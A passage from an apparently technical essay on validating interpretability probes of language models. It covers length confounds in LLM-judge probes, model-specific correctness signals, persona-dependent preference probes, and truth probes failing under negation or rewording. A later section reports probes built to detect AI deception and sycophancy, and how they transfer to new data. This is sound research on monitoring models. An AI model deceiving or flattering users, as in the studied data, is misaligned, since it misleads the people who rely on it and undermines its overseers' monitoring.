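Another option is to keep all the items but compare only those with the same value of the cue. *Will the Judge Flip?* does this for probes that predict whether a judge will change its choice when the answers swap places. The judge's initial choice is itself a clue, so the paper includes an AUROC that compares only items with the same initial choice. For Qwen3-8B, this lowered the probe's score from 0.850 to 0.785. A baseline that used the judge's confidence, its output scores, the answer lengths and the initial choice fell from 0.776 to 0.660. So some of the probe's success came from the initial choice, but its lead over the baseline grew. To check for length in the same way, a researcher could group pairs by length gap and compute the AUROC within each group.

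### Shuffled labels and control tasks

The shuffled-label score of 0.507 suggests that a leak between training and test data isn't inflating the probe's accuracy. It doesn't rule out reliance on length, because a probe that read only length would also score about 50% on shuffled labels.

The idea of comparing a probe with one trained on meaningless labels comes largely from Hewitt and Liang, but their control tasks were stricter than shuffling the labels. They gave each word a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so the control measured how well a probe could do using word identity, a cue they suspected. They called the difference between accuracy on the real task and accuracy on the control task "selectivity".

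In Hewitt and Liang's comparison of ELMo's layers, linear probes for parts of speech were 0.6 points more accurate on the first layer than on the second, but their selectivity was lower (26.0 points against 31.4). The higher accuracy may therefore not mean that the first layer represents parts of speech better. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the word is easier to recognise from the first layer, and that the probe relied on this.

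*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that success on random tags comes entirely from the probe. A prompt-based probe that had seemed the most selective by other tests scored 74.5% on random tags, which would make it the least selective. A representation that makes words easy to recognise also helps the probe predict random tags. Accuracy on random tags therefore depends on both the probe and the representation, so it doesn't measure only the probe's capacity to memorise.

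For judges, the natural equivalent is to shuffle the labels in a way that preserves their link with length. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a similar control for position. Its probes predict which activations from a written chain of reasoning will produce the right answer when copied into a run that answers directly. Activations from early positions in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position. One of the controls shuffles labels only among activations from the same position. All 50 probes beat this control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC for one model and 0.263 for the other.

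On LLMBar, a researcher could shuffle the labels separately among pairs whose first answer is shorter and pairs whose first answer is longer. The shorter answer would still win about 80% of the time, so a probe that detected length would score about 0.80 on the shuffled labels. The probe that scored 0.846 would lead this control by about 0.05, instead of 0.34.

A lead of 0.05 may sound as if the probe reads almost nothing except length, but accuracies don't add up. Suppose one score based on length is right 79.9% of the time and another based on quality is right 68.6% of the time. If the two are independent once we know the label, and each follows a normal distribution with the same spread for both labels, the best combination has an accuracy of

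Φ(√(Φ⁻¹(0.799)² + Φ⁻¹(0.686)²)) ≈ 0.83.

This is close to the 0.846 that Mukherjee and Sitaram observed. Their uncorrected probe behaves roughly as if it combined a strong length cue with another, weaker signal.

### Predicting the gain from length alone

A classifier trained only on surface features is a useful baseline for any probe. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), for example, a probe detected questions about events after the model's training cutoff with 98.2% accuracy. A classifier using simple text features reached about 95%, because the year in the question was nearly enough to determine the answer.

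Mukherjee and Sitaram use this baseline as a diagnostic. Before fitting a probe, they measure the cross-validated accuracy of a classifier that predicts the human labels from length alone. The table shows this accuracy for their eight benchmarks, along with the average accuracies of the judges and probes. None of these probes has had surface features removed.

| Benchmark | Length only | Verdict | Order-averaged verdict | Logit-lens probe | Residual-stream probe |
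|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 0.96 | 0.620 | 0.684 | 0.840 | 0.907 |
| LLMBar, adversarial | 0.80 | 0.483 | 0.456 | 0.758 | 0.846 |
| RewardBench, easy | 0.77 | 0.690 | 0.815 | 0.868 | 0.879 |
| MT-Bench | 0.62 | 0.626 | 0.697 | 0.739 | 0.756 |
| Chatbot Arena | 0.59 | 0.566 | 0.616 | 0.623 | 0.631 |
| JudgeBench | 0.52 | 0.516 | 0.545 | 0.540 | 0.548 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.51 | 0.564 | 0.608 | 0.622 | 0.647 |
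| HH-RLHF | 0.49 | 0.551 | 0.582 | 0.563 | 0.555 |

RewardBench 2 is the most confounded dataset. The logit-lens probe beats the stated verdict by 0.220 there, but 0.064 of that comes from averaging over both orders, which needs no labels. The remaining 0.156 may largely reflect length, which alone scores 0.96, higher than either probe. With all nine surface features removed, a probe was still 0.086 more accurate than its shuffled control, so the activations do contain other information, though much less than the table suggests.

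Length predicts JudgeBench's labels barely better than chance, so the benchmark is clean by this measure. The logit-lens probe scores 0.024 higher than the stated verdict and 0.005 lower than the order-averaged one. Neither the verdicts nor the probes do much better than chance, so there may have been little information about the right answer, at least in a form a linear probe can read.

The more accurately length alone predicts a benchmark's labels, the more the logit-lens probe tends to improve on the stated verdict. The rank correlation across the eight benchmarks is 0.90, and it stays between 0.86 and 0.96 when Mukherjee and Sitaram leave out any one benchmark. They conclude that probes help most when surface cues strongly predict the labels, because that is where the judges' verdicts go wrong.

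The probe's gain would also tend to rise with the diagnostic if the probe read only length, which it can learn when length predicts the training labels. We can check this by calculating the same gain for the length-only classifier in the table. Its gain over the stated verdict is 0.34 on RewardBench 2, about zero on JudgeBench and −0.06 on HH-RLHF, and across all eight benchmarks the gain has a rank correlation of about 0.93 with the diagnostic. We therefore can't tell from the probe's correlation of 0.90 whether probes recover a judgement missing from the verdict or just pick up length. Evidence that they recover a judgement has to come from the controlled comparisons and from benchmarks such as MT-Bench, where the probe beats length and also beats the order-averaged verdict, though only by 0.04 over the verdict.

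Using many judges doesn't fix this. Mukherjee and Sitaram also fit the relation to all 400 combinations of judge and benchmark, and find that a 10-point rise in length-only accuracy goes with about 5.3 points more gain. But those combinations still contain only eight values of length-only accuracy.

The judges aren't independent either, as six of them are Qwen2.5 models. To allow for this, Mukherjee and Sitaram estimated the uncertainty by resampling whole model families instead of single judges. The average gain over the stated verdict changed from 0.117 (95% interval 0.105 to 0.129) to 0.108 (0.089 to 0.127). It was positive in all 21 families, so the result clearly doesn't depend on a few related models. Both intervals treat the test questions as fixed, so they cover variation across models but not across questions.

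Mukherjee and Sitaram suggest, as a rule of thumb, using a probe when length alone reaches about 0.75 and otherwise settling for the order-averaged verdict. No benchmark in the table falls between 0.62 and 0.77, so any threshold in that range would fit the data equally well.

The diagnostic can also miss a length cue that favours longer answers in one category and shorter answers in another. In a test set with equal numbers of RewardBench's chat and maths pairs, always choosing the shorter answer would score only 57%, so the set would seem fairly free of length bias. But choosing the longer answer for chat and the shorter one for maths would score 86%, and a linear probe could learn this rule if the model represents combinations such as "longer and about maths" as separate directions. Running the length-only classifier on each category separately would reveal the problem.

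### Where the gain disappears

On HH-RLHF, the benchmark where length is least predictive, Mukherjee and Sitaram resampled by family and found a gain of 0.010 over the stated verdict, with an interval that included zero. The order-averaged verdict beat both probes. Results on JudgeBench were similar. On benchmarks like these, running each pair in both orders helps at least as much as training a logit-lens probe.

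Mukherjee and Sitaram also predicted that probes would have no advantage when a judge scores one answer at a time against a rubric, because there is no rival answer that could win by being longer or coming first. They tested this on Samiksha and Pariksha, two sets of answers in Indian languages with human scores. On Samiksha, the average correlation with the human scores was −0.006 for the judges' stated scores and 0.017 for the probes' scores. On Pariksha, the figures were 0.013 and −0.053.

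The probes had no advantage, but this only weakly supports the explanation, because nothing in the test agreed with people. A probe can fail to beat the output because the output already expresses what the model represents, or because the test is too noisy to detect any signal. Each benchmark had only 80 human scores, so a single judge's correlation has a margin of error of about 0.22. Judges can do far better on this kind of task. Mukherjee and colleagues found that on subjective rubrics in Indian languages, judges reached 58% to 66% of the level of agreement between people. Rubric scoring also may not remove the length cue, because a judge can still give long answers higher scores.

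The result seems to conflict with *Beyond the Surface* (Lai, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), which got closer to human ratings of single answers by combining rating scores from several layers of a judge. Mukherjee and Sitaram see no contradiction, because their own work mostly compares pairs, uses adversarial data, trains a probe and reads a different quantity, while Lai and colleagues score single answers on ordinary data without training. But the difference between pairs and single answers can't explain the conflict with the rubric result, which also concerns single answers.

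They propose more broadly that reading the internals helps whenever the error arises at the output stage. A preference for long answers would be one such error. Another would be badly calibrated rating probabilities, which Mukherjee and Sitaram suggest could explain the gains from combining layers. The proposal is plausible and fits the finding by Girrbach and colleagues that probes help when a judge's output probabilities are poorly calibrated. But almost any result could fit it unless someone measures the output error separately, for example by recalibrating the judges' rating probabilities with human labels and checking whether the advantage of the inner layers disappears.

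### Cues that the controls leave in

Mukherjee and Sitaram say that they controlled only for the features they measured, and LLMBar has at least one other cue that could matter a lot. In the largest group of adversarial pairs, 134 of the 319, LLaMA-7B wrote the right answer, and a stronger model or a person wrote the wrong one. A probe trained on these pairs could learn to recognise a weak model's prose and choose it. Counting lists, headers and digits or balancing the lengths would probably not remove that cue. Some of the 0.686 may therefore reflect who wrote the answer rather than whether it follows the instruction.

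A researcher could separate the two properties by crossing them, as Cho and colleagues did with morality and grammar. For each pair of similar instructions, both the weak and the strong model would answer both instructions. The two models would then supply the right answer equally often, so a probe that had only learned to recognise LLaMA-7B would score 50%.

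## Checking whether the probe reads the model's judgement or the text

A probe can pass every test for length and position and still detect only an item's topic. Gemma-3-27B tends to choose maths problems and avoid harmful requests, so a probe that recognises those topics can predict many of its choices. But any model that reads the tasks would represent their topics, so these predictions alone don't show that the probe reads Gemma's judgement. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, an early report on the project by Gilg and colleagues, separates descriptive information, such as "this is a maths problem", from evaluative information, meaning how much the model favours the task.

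Researchers can check whether a probe reads the model's judgement or the text in two main ways. The first is to fit the same kind of probe to a different model that has read the same items. If it does equally well, the result doesn't depend on anything specific to the original model. The second is to change the model's evaluation of an item without changing the item, and see whether the probe's score changes too.

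### Fitting the probe to another reader

A text encoder turns a passage into a single list of numbers, usually for search. Gilg and colleagues fitted a probe to the output of one encoder, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, to predict each model's task utilities. Probes on the models' own activations predicted the utilities better, with correlations on held-out tasks of 0.867 for Gemma-3-27B and 0.943 for Qwen-3.5-122B.

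They then trained on 13 topics and tested on the fourteenth, repeating this for every topic. The correlations fell to 0.834 and 0.872, and the lead over the encoder grew. This comparison is more informative, because picking up the model's general preference for maths doesn't help a probe rank tasks on a topic that wasn't in its training data.

The size of the lead also depends on how good the encoder is. In the early report, a similar test gave 0.82 for Gemma and 0.35 for a small sentence encoder. Gemma captures the meaning of text far better, which could explain much of that gap. The same report also tested Gemma from before the instruction training that shaped the assistant's preferences, and that version scored 0.63. Evidently, a large model trained only to predict text can reach much of the 0.82 score.

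*Why2Speak* (2026) compared probes that predict a model's decision to intervene with a simple baseline, a logistic regression on the words of the prompt. Before the model had reasoned about the decision, the probes predicted it only modestly better than the baseline. After the reasoning, they did substantially better, which suggests that the earlier probes had mostly picked up predictable features of the prompt.

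When the label describes a finished text, another model's activations can often predict it as well as those of the model that wrote the text. In *Grounding Probes* (2026), probes on models that only read a response detected whether the source documents supported it, with an AUROC of 0.879 to 0.894. *External Observers May See More Clearly* (2026) found that a smaller model's activations located the start of hallucinated passages at least as well as those of the model that wrote them.

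Both summaries are in the prompt, so any capable model can represent which one is more coherent. If a probe on Llama's activations matches the human raters as well as a probe on Gemma's, either probe may be a good grader, but neither result is much evidence about how Gemma judges. A stricter test would use a label that differs between models.

### Predicting a model's own mistakes

Whether a model will answer a question correctly depends on the model, so we might expect its own activations to predict this best. Ashuach, Ein-Dor and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Masked by Consensus*, using Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B on three sets of factual questions and two of maths problems. They recorded each model's activation at the last token of the question, before it answered, and fitted a probe to predict whether the answer would be right. They then tried to predict the same labels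 from the activations of the other two models and from the Qwen3 encoder.

Over the full test sets, a model's own activations had no consistent advantage in predicting its mistakes. Other models' activations did as well for every model on maths and for two of the three on facts. The exception was Gemma, whose own activations led by about 0.02 AUROC. But Gemma's activations were also usually the best at predicting the other models' mistakes, so it may represent questions better.

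Two earlier papers reached a similar result. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) found that a predictor trained on many models' past answers predicted the correctness of other models' answers no worse than that of its own, and concluded that models have little knowledge of their own correctness. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) attributed much of the reported accuracy of hallucination prediction to clues in the question.

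Ashuach and colleagues argue that this conclusion was premature, because models tend to fail on the same questions. Any two of their models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the maths problems. A probe on Llama's activations that could tell perfectly whether Llama would be right, but contained no information about Gemma, would still correctly predict whether Gemma would be right on about 80% of the factual questions. It would be wrong on all of the other 20%, where one model is right and the other wrong.

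They therefore trained the probes on all the questions and tested them on the disagreements alone. In that subset, Gemma is right exactly when Llama is wrong, so a probe retrained on it could predict Gemma's correctness perfectly by reversing the sign of the signal in Llama for its own correctness. Training on all the questions prevents this because the probe learns that Gemma is more likely to be right when Llama is right.

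On the disputed factual questions, every model's own activations now did better than the others', in all nine combinations of model and dataset. The advantage was about 5%, but this is a share of the distance left to a perfect score:

(own AUROC − best other AUROC) / (1 − best other AUROC).

The AUROC gap between a model's own probe and the best other model's probe is small. When Ashuach and colleagues added a larger model, Qwen-3-32B, to the comparison, the statistically significant gaps ranged from 0.015 to 0.034, averaged over layers. The largest was Gemma's on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and it closed 6.8% of the distance to a perfect score. That implies scores of about 0.50 for the best other model and 0.53 for Gemma. The same arithmetic gives Gemma's own probe about 0.75 over the full TriviaQA set, so nearly all of its success came from identifying questions that are hard for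 every model.

The test may also exaggerate the advantage, since it penalises a probe on Llama for whatever it has learned about Llama. Still, a model's own activations would not consistently have the advantage if activations contained nothing specific to the model they came from. I think the finding shows only that activations contain some weak model-specific information about factual correctness.

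For maths, no advantage appeared even on the disagreements, and no layer gave a consistent one. The advantage for facts was near zero in the early layers, became reliably positive 25% to 40% of the way through the model, and then grew. A plausible explanation is that models differ in which facts they have memorised, while the difficulty of a maths problem depends mostly on the problem.

A further control tests how well a probe can predict the model's correctness from the subject of a question. Ashuach and colleagues replaced each question with a sentence listing only its names and nouns, ran the model on that sentence, and used probes to predict whether the model would answer the original question correctly. On the factual datasets, these probes kept between 54% and 75% of the original probes' margin above chance. On GSM1K, a set of school maths problems, they did no better than chance.

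### Recall and truth

The model-specific signal for facts could also come from recall rather than an assessment of the answer. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, argue that activations mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something it associates with the subject. For example, a model that answers "Chicago" is right when completing "Barack Obama studied in the city of" and wrong when naming the city where he was born, but both answers may come from the same strong association.

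To separate errors that depend on the subject from plain guesses, the researchers blocked attention from the subject's name and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed. They called an error an associated hallucination if the change was larger than the average for correct answers, and an unassociated hallucination otherwise. An example of an unassociated hallucination is a model naming Portland as the birthplace of somebody it knows nothing about.

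They then tried to tell each kind of error from correct answers. The table gives the AUROC for three methods.

| Method | LLaMA-3-8B, associated | LLaMA-3-8B, unassociated | Mistral-7B, associated | Mistral-7B, unassociated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Subject's Wikipedia page views | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.84 |

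The last row uses only page views, not the model's activations. Page views do almost as well as the probe on unassociated errors, so a probe that scores about 0.9 on such data might mostly be detecting whether the subject is well known. On associated errors, where the correct answers and the mistakes both concern familiar subjects, page views are useless and the probe loses most of its advantage.

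A score of 0.69 is still well above guessing, so the activations contain something more than familiarity, at least in LLaMA. Cheang and colleagues also read the last token only at the final layer, and a middle layer might have given a better score. Their experiments cover short factual completions in two fairly small models. I take the results to show that these probes mostly detect recall, and that the part related to truth is much weaker than the headline accuracies suggest.

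The mix of errors in the test set therefore matters a lot. Only 16% of LLaMA's errors were associated ones, but the share was about 29% for the most popular subjects, which people presumably ask about more often. A researcher could report the two kinds of error separately, as Cheang and colleagues recommend, or at least check how well the subject's popularity predicts the labels.

### Changing the evaluation but not the item

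The second check is practical because a model's preferences are easier to change than its knowledge. Gilg and colleagues paired each of 500 harmful requests with a benign request on the same topic. For each request, they gave the model a ready-made reply that carried it out, then read the probe at the end of the reply. They ran this once with no special prompt and once with a prompt describing a character who enjoys cruelty. The table shows the average probe score for harmful items minus the average for benign ones.

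| Prompt | Probe on Gemma-3-27B | Probe on the text encoder |
|---|---|---|
| None | −4.52 | −3.23 |
| Evil character | +1.15 | −1.01 |

With the evil prompt, Gemma's probe scored the harmful items higher, while the encoder's probe still scored the benign ones higher. A prompt for another character, Aura, which claims to have an inner life, narrowed the gap between the Gemma probe's scores for benign and harmful items but didn't reverse it, so adding a character isn't enough to cause the reversal.

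However, the encoder's difference did shrink by more than two thirds. The evil prompt is part of the conversation, so a text encoder can take account of its words. When a different prompt told the model to lie, the encoder's probe even reversed its scores for true and false statements. A reversal in the model's probe is therefore convincing only if the encoder's probe does not also reverse when the encoder is given the same prompt.

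The difference on harmful requests also clearly changed sign in only one setting. When Gilg and colleagues read the probe at the end of the user's request, or used Qwen, the difference moved towards zero but didn't cross it.

Smaller changes in preference gave more consistent results. Adding "you adore cheese" to the prompt raised the probe's scores for tasks about cheese, and "you hate cheese" lowered them. For tasks on the subject named in the prompt, the change in score correlated at about 0.95 with the change in how often the model chose the task. The opposite effects of "adore" and "hate" show that the probe wasn't just reacting to a word that appeared in both the prompt and the task. They also make a high correlation easier to get, since scores that only move in the right direction will correlate fairly well with the changes in choice.

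A subtler test changed one sentence in a ten-sentence biography so that the character was either fascinated or bored by a subject. When the two biographies were compared, the probe ranked the matching task first out of 50 in 36 of 40 cases on Gemma and 26 of 28 on Qwen. A probe that relied on the general content of the biography and the tasks would have had almost no information to tell the two biographies apart.

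### Prediction across seven personas

Gilg and colleagues also tested whether a probe trained on the default assistant could predict the choices of six other characters. They ran the model with each character's prompt, applied the probe, and compared its scores with that character's utilities. Their baseline was the correlation between the assistant's utilities and the character's, which is roughly what we would expect if the probe always tracked the assistant's preferences.

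The probe beat this baseline for all six personas. For the evil persona, the probe's correlation was 0.243, compared with −0.146 for the baseline. When a probe was trained on each of the seven personas and tested on the other six, it beat its baseline in all 42 combinations.

The positive result for the evil character is interesting because the assistant's preferences correlate slightly negatively with that character's. But a correlation of 0.243 accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the character's utilities. The result may also depend on details of the method, since the early report got −0.16 for a character with the same name and a similar description, using different data and a neighbouring token and layer.

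The probes' predictions shifted with the persona in the prompt, but remained strongly biased towards the persona in the training data. Excluding the default assistant, their predictions had an average correlation of 0.67 with the training persona's preferences and 0.43 with those of the persona in the prompt. Increasing the number of training personas from one to four, with the total number of tasks fixed at 2,000, raised the average correlation on unseen personas from 0.49 to 0.71.

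### Preference or compliance with the prompt

These results could also be explained if the probe tracks how well a reply or task fits the persona prompt. A reply that carries out a harmful request fits the evil prompt, and a task about cheese fits a prompt about loving cheese.

Gilg and colleagues give several reasons to doubt this. In one experiment, they used eleven characters created by extra training rather than a prompt. A probe trained on the ordinary Llama-3.1-8B predicted these characters' preferences better than the baseline, though this was at the best layer for each character, which inflates the result. In another, the prompt expressed a love of maths and a dislike of cheese, and the task was a maths problem about cheese. The prompt doesn't specify which preference takes priority, but the probe's scores still followed the model's choices, with a correlation of 0.88. Adding the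 probe direction to a benign task made even the evil character choose it, whereas a compliance signal should have favoured the harmful task.

They also point out that the probe's training data contained no persona prompts, but they acknowledge that this is an argument about what to expect, not a test.

However, after Qwen-3.5-122B was itself trained to be a sadist, the default assistant's probe failed almost completely on the new model (−0.10), and the sadist's probe failed on the original (0.05). This suggests that a character acquired through training can have preferences the original probe can't read, though it isn't evidence for compliance in particular.

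The combined evidence makes simple compliance unlikely, but it is harder to exclude a broader version, in which the direction represents what counts as a good choice for whatever role the model is playing. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) fitted directions for "factuality" and "ethics". When they told the model that it was opposite day and gave two examples of reversed answers, both directions reversed. They suspected that the directions had tracked which answer the model was supposed to give, so they added opposite-day examples to the training data. After a role-play about the model's consciousness, the improved factuality direction still reversed on questions about that subject, but not on general science questions. Science-fiction stories had much less effect than role-play, which is one reason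 the researchers think the model was playing a part rather than changing its beliefs.

A probe's score can also reverse when the change in the model is very shallow. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) wrote system prompts to convince Llama 3.3 70B of false claims, such as that cakes should bake at 450°F. A standard truth probe then tended to classify the false claims as true and the correct ones as false, except for the most absurd claims. But the model often abandoned a false claim when they told it to rely on common sense or had another model argue with it.

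Another way of reading the activations may detect what the truth probe misses. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, used a Jacobian lens, which translates activations from the middle layers into words. When they put a false fact in the prompt of an ordinary Qwen3-8B, words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared more often in the lens's output than without it. This doesn't contradict the finding of Slocum and colleagues, who used different models and prompts. But the original judgement may still be present in the activations where the truth direction doesn't capture it.

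A researcher could keep two summaries fixed and ask an LLM judge to play a reader who enjoys disjointed prose. If the probe's ranking of the summaries reverses, the researcher could then ask, in the same conversation, which summary most people would find more coherent. If the original ranking returned, the probe would be tracking the question asked, and the judge would still have its ordinary judgement available while playing the part.

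## Testing the probe on unfamiliar kinds of data

Accuracy on held-out items shows how well a probe works on data like its training data. Most uses differ from training in some way, such as a new subject, a new question or a model with a reason to mislead. Researchers can test how well the probe handles these differences by changing the data in steps. The examples below assume a probe trained on plain statements such as "The city of Paris is in France."

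| What changes | Example | What a failure can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Items | "The city of Lima is in Peru." | The probe memorised its training examples. |
| Topic | "Copper is a metal." | It learned words or facts from one subject. |
| Negation | "The city of Paris is not in Peru." | It detects whether words belong together. |
| Wording or format | "In France, the city of Paris is." | It depends on the phrasing of the training sentences. |
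| Task | Choosing the more coherent of two summaries | It learned something specific to one kind of judgement. |
| Motive for speaking | Agreeing with a user's mistake | It works on plain claims but misses dishonesty. |

The order is approximate, and a probe may pass a test near the bottom of the table after failing one near the top. It helps to change one thing at a time, because if a probe fails on a new topic in a new format, we can't tell which change caused the failure. The probe's sign and threshold should also come from the original data, because choosing them on the new data requires labels that the researcher wouldn't have in practice.

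New topics often cost little, as Gilg and colleagues found when they held out whole topics. Negation can do far more damage.

### Negated sentences

*Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) tested Azaria and Mitchell's classifier and CCS on LLaMA 30B and found that both failed to generalise in basic ways. For example, Azaria and Mitchell's classifier failed on negated versions of its training statements.

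A probe could fail on unfamiliar data if it detected whether the words in a statement belong together. "Paris" and "France" do, so the probe would correctly classify "Paris is in France" as true, but it would also classify "Paris is not in France" as true.

On negated statements, such a probe would have an AUROC near 0, whereas guessing would give 0.5. Almost every false statement would score above almost every true one, so reversing the sign of the scores would give an AUROC near 1.

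Mixing plain and negated statements in one test set hides the difference in how a probe performs on them. Suppose a probe gives a score of 1 to true plain statements and false negated ones, and −1 to the rest. The AUROC is 1 for the plain statements and 0 for the negated ones, but 0.5 for an equal mixture. A researcher who saw only the 0.5 might conclude that the probe had found nothing, so it is better to report the AUROC for each kind separately.

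Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explain the failure with two directions. One separates true from false statements whether or not they contain a negation. The other separates them in opposite ways for plain and negated statements. In simplified form, with the shared part of the activation left out,

x = t·g + t·n·a,

where t is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, n is 1 for a plain statement and −1 for a negated one, g is the general truth direction, and a is the direction whose meaning depends on negation.

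If we fit a difference-of-means probe to plain statements, true ones average g + a and false ones −g − a, so the probe direction is 2(g + a). A true negated statement has the activation g − a. If g and a are perpendicular, its score is

2(g + a)·(g − a) = 2(‖g‖² − ‖a‖²).

The probe therefore works on negated statements if g is longer than a, and gets them backwards if a is longer. If we train the probe on equal numbers of plain and negated statements, a cancels out and the probe direction is 2g, which works on both.

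*Truth is Universal* reports these two directions in Gemma-7B, LLaMA2-13B and LLaMA3-8B. A classifier built on them distinguished simple true and false statements with 94% accuracy and detected more complex lies with 95% accuracy.

The layer also affects whether a probe trained only on plain statements fails on negated ones. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained a probe at each of the 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B, using only plain statements about cities. From layer 4 onwards, the probes were almost perfect on new plain statements. On negated statements, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC of about 0, while those from the middle layers worked well.

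The two directions' shares of the variation related to truth fit this pattern. At layer 7, the negation-dependent direction accounted for about 38% and the general one for about 10%. At layer 12, the layer that Bürger and colleagues had studied, each accounted for about 33%. In later layers, the general direction accounted for the larger share. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-direction picture describes a transitional stage in the model's processing.

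Layer 4 and a middle layer both score almost perfectly on plain statements, so a researcher who chose a layer using only those statements would have no reason to prefer the middle one. Adding some negated statements to the validation data would show the difference between the two layers.

### New wording and format

A probe can fail on reworded statements because its direction no longer fits, or because the model no longer represents the judgement clearly enough for any probe to read. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested for the second problem in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* by training new probes on altered statements.

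They used ten models and four datasets, and fitted more than 2,000 probes. They altered the text by adding one to five typos, inserting stray punctuation as often as every five characters, reversing the word order in the style of Yoda from *Star Wars*, translating it into French or Spanish, or negating it. They measured how unusual each version was by its perplexity, which is the exponential of the average negative log probability that the model gives each token. A perplexity of 10 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had been choosing between ten equally likely tokens.

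On the original text of Azaria and Mitchell's statements, a linear probe, a small neural network and P(True) all had AUROCs of at least 0.96 with Llama 3.1 8B. AUROC fell as perplexity rose, with slopes of −0.43 for the linear probe, −0.46 for the neural network and −0.64 for P(True). The neural network's AUROC fell more steeply on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, with a slope of −1.76.

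Gaps in the model's knowledge don't seem to explain the decline. When Haller and colleagues kept only the MMLU questions that the model answered correctly, the neural network's AUROC was higher, but it fell at least as steeply as it did on the full set of questions.

Translation lowered AUROC more than its small effect on perplexity would suggest. Negation left AUROC unchanged for both kinds of probe. This supports the view that probes do poorly on negated statements because of the direction they have learned, since a probe trained on negated statements can classify them well.

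The comparison between models is less convincing. On the same true and false statements, the neural network's slope ranged from −0.07 for Gemma 3 4B to −1.53 for Llama 3.1 70B. This doesn't necessarily mean that larger models are more fragile, because typos may raise a larger model's perplexity less, in which case the same loss of AUROC would give a steeper slope. The units are also unclear, because Haller and colleagues call the slopes standardised, but no slope could be steeper than −1 if both variables were standardised.

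Some of the decline may also come from the alterations themselves. A random typo can make a label wrong by changing a fact, for example by turning an atomic number of 10 into 19. The researchers also chose each layer using the original text, so a different layer might have worked better on the altered versions. Still, they found the same general decline with several kinds of alteration, and a probe fitted to clean text would probably do even worse on typos than one fitted to typos.

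The words around a statement also affect the probe. Poulis and colleagues compared probes trained on a bare statement with probes trained on the same statement after a question about whether it was correct. For simple facts, the two probe directions were almost perpendicular in the early and middle layers, and at some layers a probe trained without the question did much worse when the question was present. Different wordings of the question gave very similar directions. A researcher should therefore train a probe with the same prompt that will be used later, or at least request the same judgement in both cases.

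The question also improved transfer between tasks. Without it, a probe trained on sums with two operations, such as "(37 + 15) − 4 = 48", transferred weakly to statements about cities. Adding the question raised the average AUROC on those statements to 0.96.

Bajwa and Poesio trained probes on Llama 3.1 8B to detect three behaviours, then tested each on data from another source. The table gives the AUROC of the best of five probes on each set, so all the scores are slightly inflated.

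| Behaviour | New data | Format | Original data | New data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | AI Liar | Similar | 1.000 | 0.992 |
| Sycophancy | Maths | Same | 0.976 | 0.879 |
| High-stakes situations | Anthropic-HH | Different | 0.996 | 0.774 |
| Deception | Roleplaying | Different | 1.000 | 0.706 |

In the deception training data, the honest and deceptive versions contain the same assistant text and differ only in the system prompt. AI Liar has the same structure. In Roleplaying, the prompt is the same and the answers differ, so the probe has to detect deception from the answers instead. Model size may also matter, since Bajwa and Poesio report that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reached 0.964 on Roleplaying with a 70-billion-parameter model.

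The sycophancy result is weaker than it looks, because a probe that detected only agreement might score almost as well. In these data, a professor states a belief, and a reply is sycophantic if it agrees with a false one. But 29% of the candid replies in the training data also agree, because the professor is right. A probe that detected only agreement would score every sycophantic reply above the 71% of candid replies that disagree and tie with the rest, for an AUROC of 0.71 + 0.29/2 = 0.855. If the maths set has a similar proportion, the best probe's 0.879 is barely above that. Bajwa and Poesio acknowledge they didn't check whether their probes relied on agreement.

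### New tasks

Maiya and colleagues tested whether probes for LLM judges work on kinds of comparison they weren't trained on, using Llama 3.1 70B and the six datasets on text quality and common sense. Each column except the last gives the scores of a supervised probe trained on the named dataset and tested on the other five. The last column gives the scores of the unsupervised probes, which barely depended on the training dataset. All figures are F1 scores.

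| Tested on | NEWSROOM | SummEval | HANNA | ROCStories | MCTACO | CaTeRS | Unsupervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEWSROOM | – | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| SummEval | 0.66 | – | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| HANNA | 0.67 | 0.62 | – | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.70–0.71 |
| ROCStories | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.79 | – | 0.99 | 0.71 | 0.98–0.99 |
| MCTACO | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.96 | – | 0.74 | 0.95 |
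| CaTeRS | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.77 | – | 0.78 |

The supervised probes' scores range from 0.58, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing, to 0.99. The unsupervised probes did at least as well in 25 of the 30 combinations and were only 0.01 behind in the other five. But the supervised probes did better when the training and test items came from the same dataset. Maiya and colleagues suggest that training on labels makes the supervised probes rely more on features of a particular task.

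Similarity between tasks doesn't predict very well how supervised probes transfer. NEWSROOM and SummEval both contain ratings of news summaries, but a probe trained on SummEval scored 0.63 on NEWSROOM. A probe trained on MCTACO, which asks for the more sensible answer to a question about a passage, scored 0.78 on NEWSROOM. The ROCStories and MCTACO probes transferred to every dataset about as well as the unsupervised ones, so supervised training doesn't always harm transfer.

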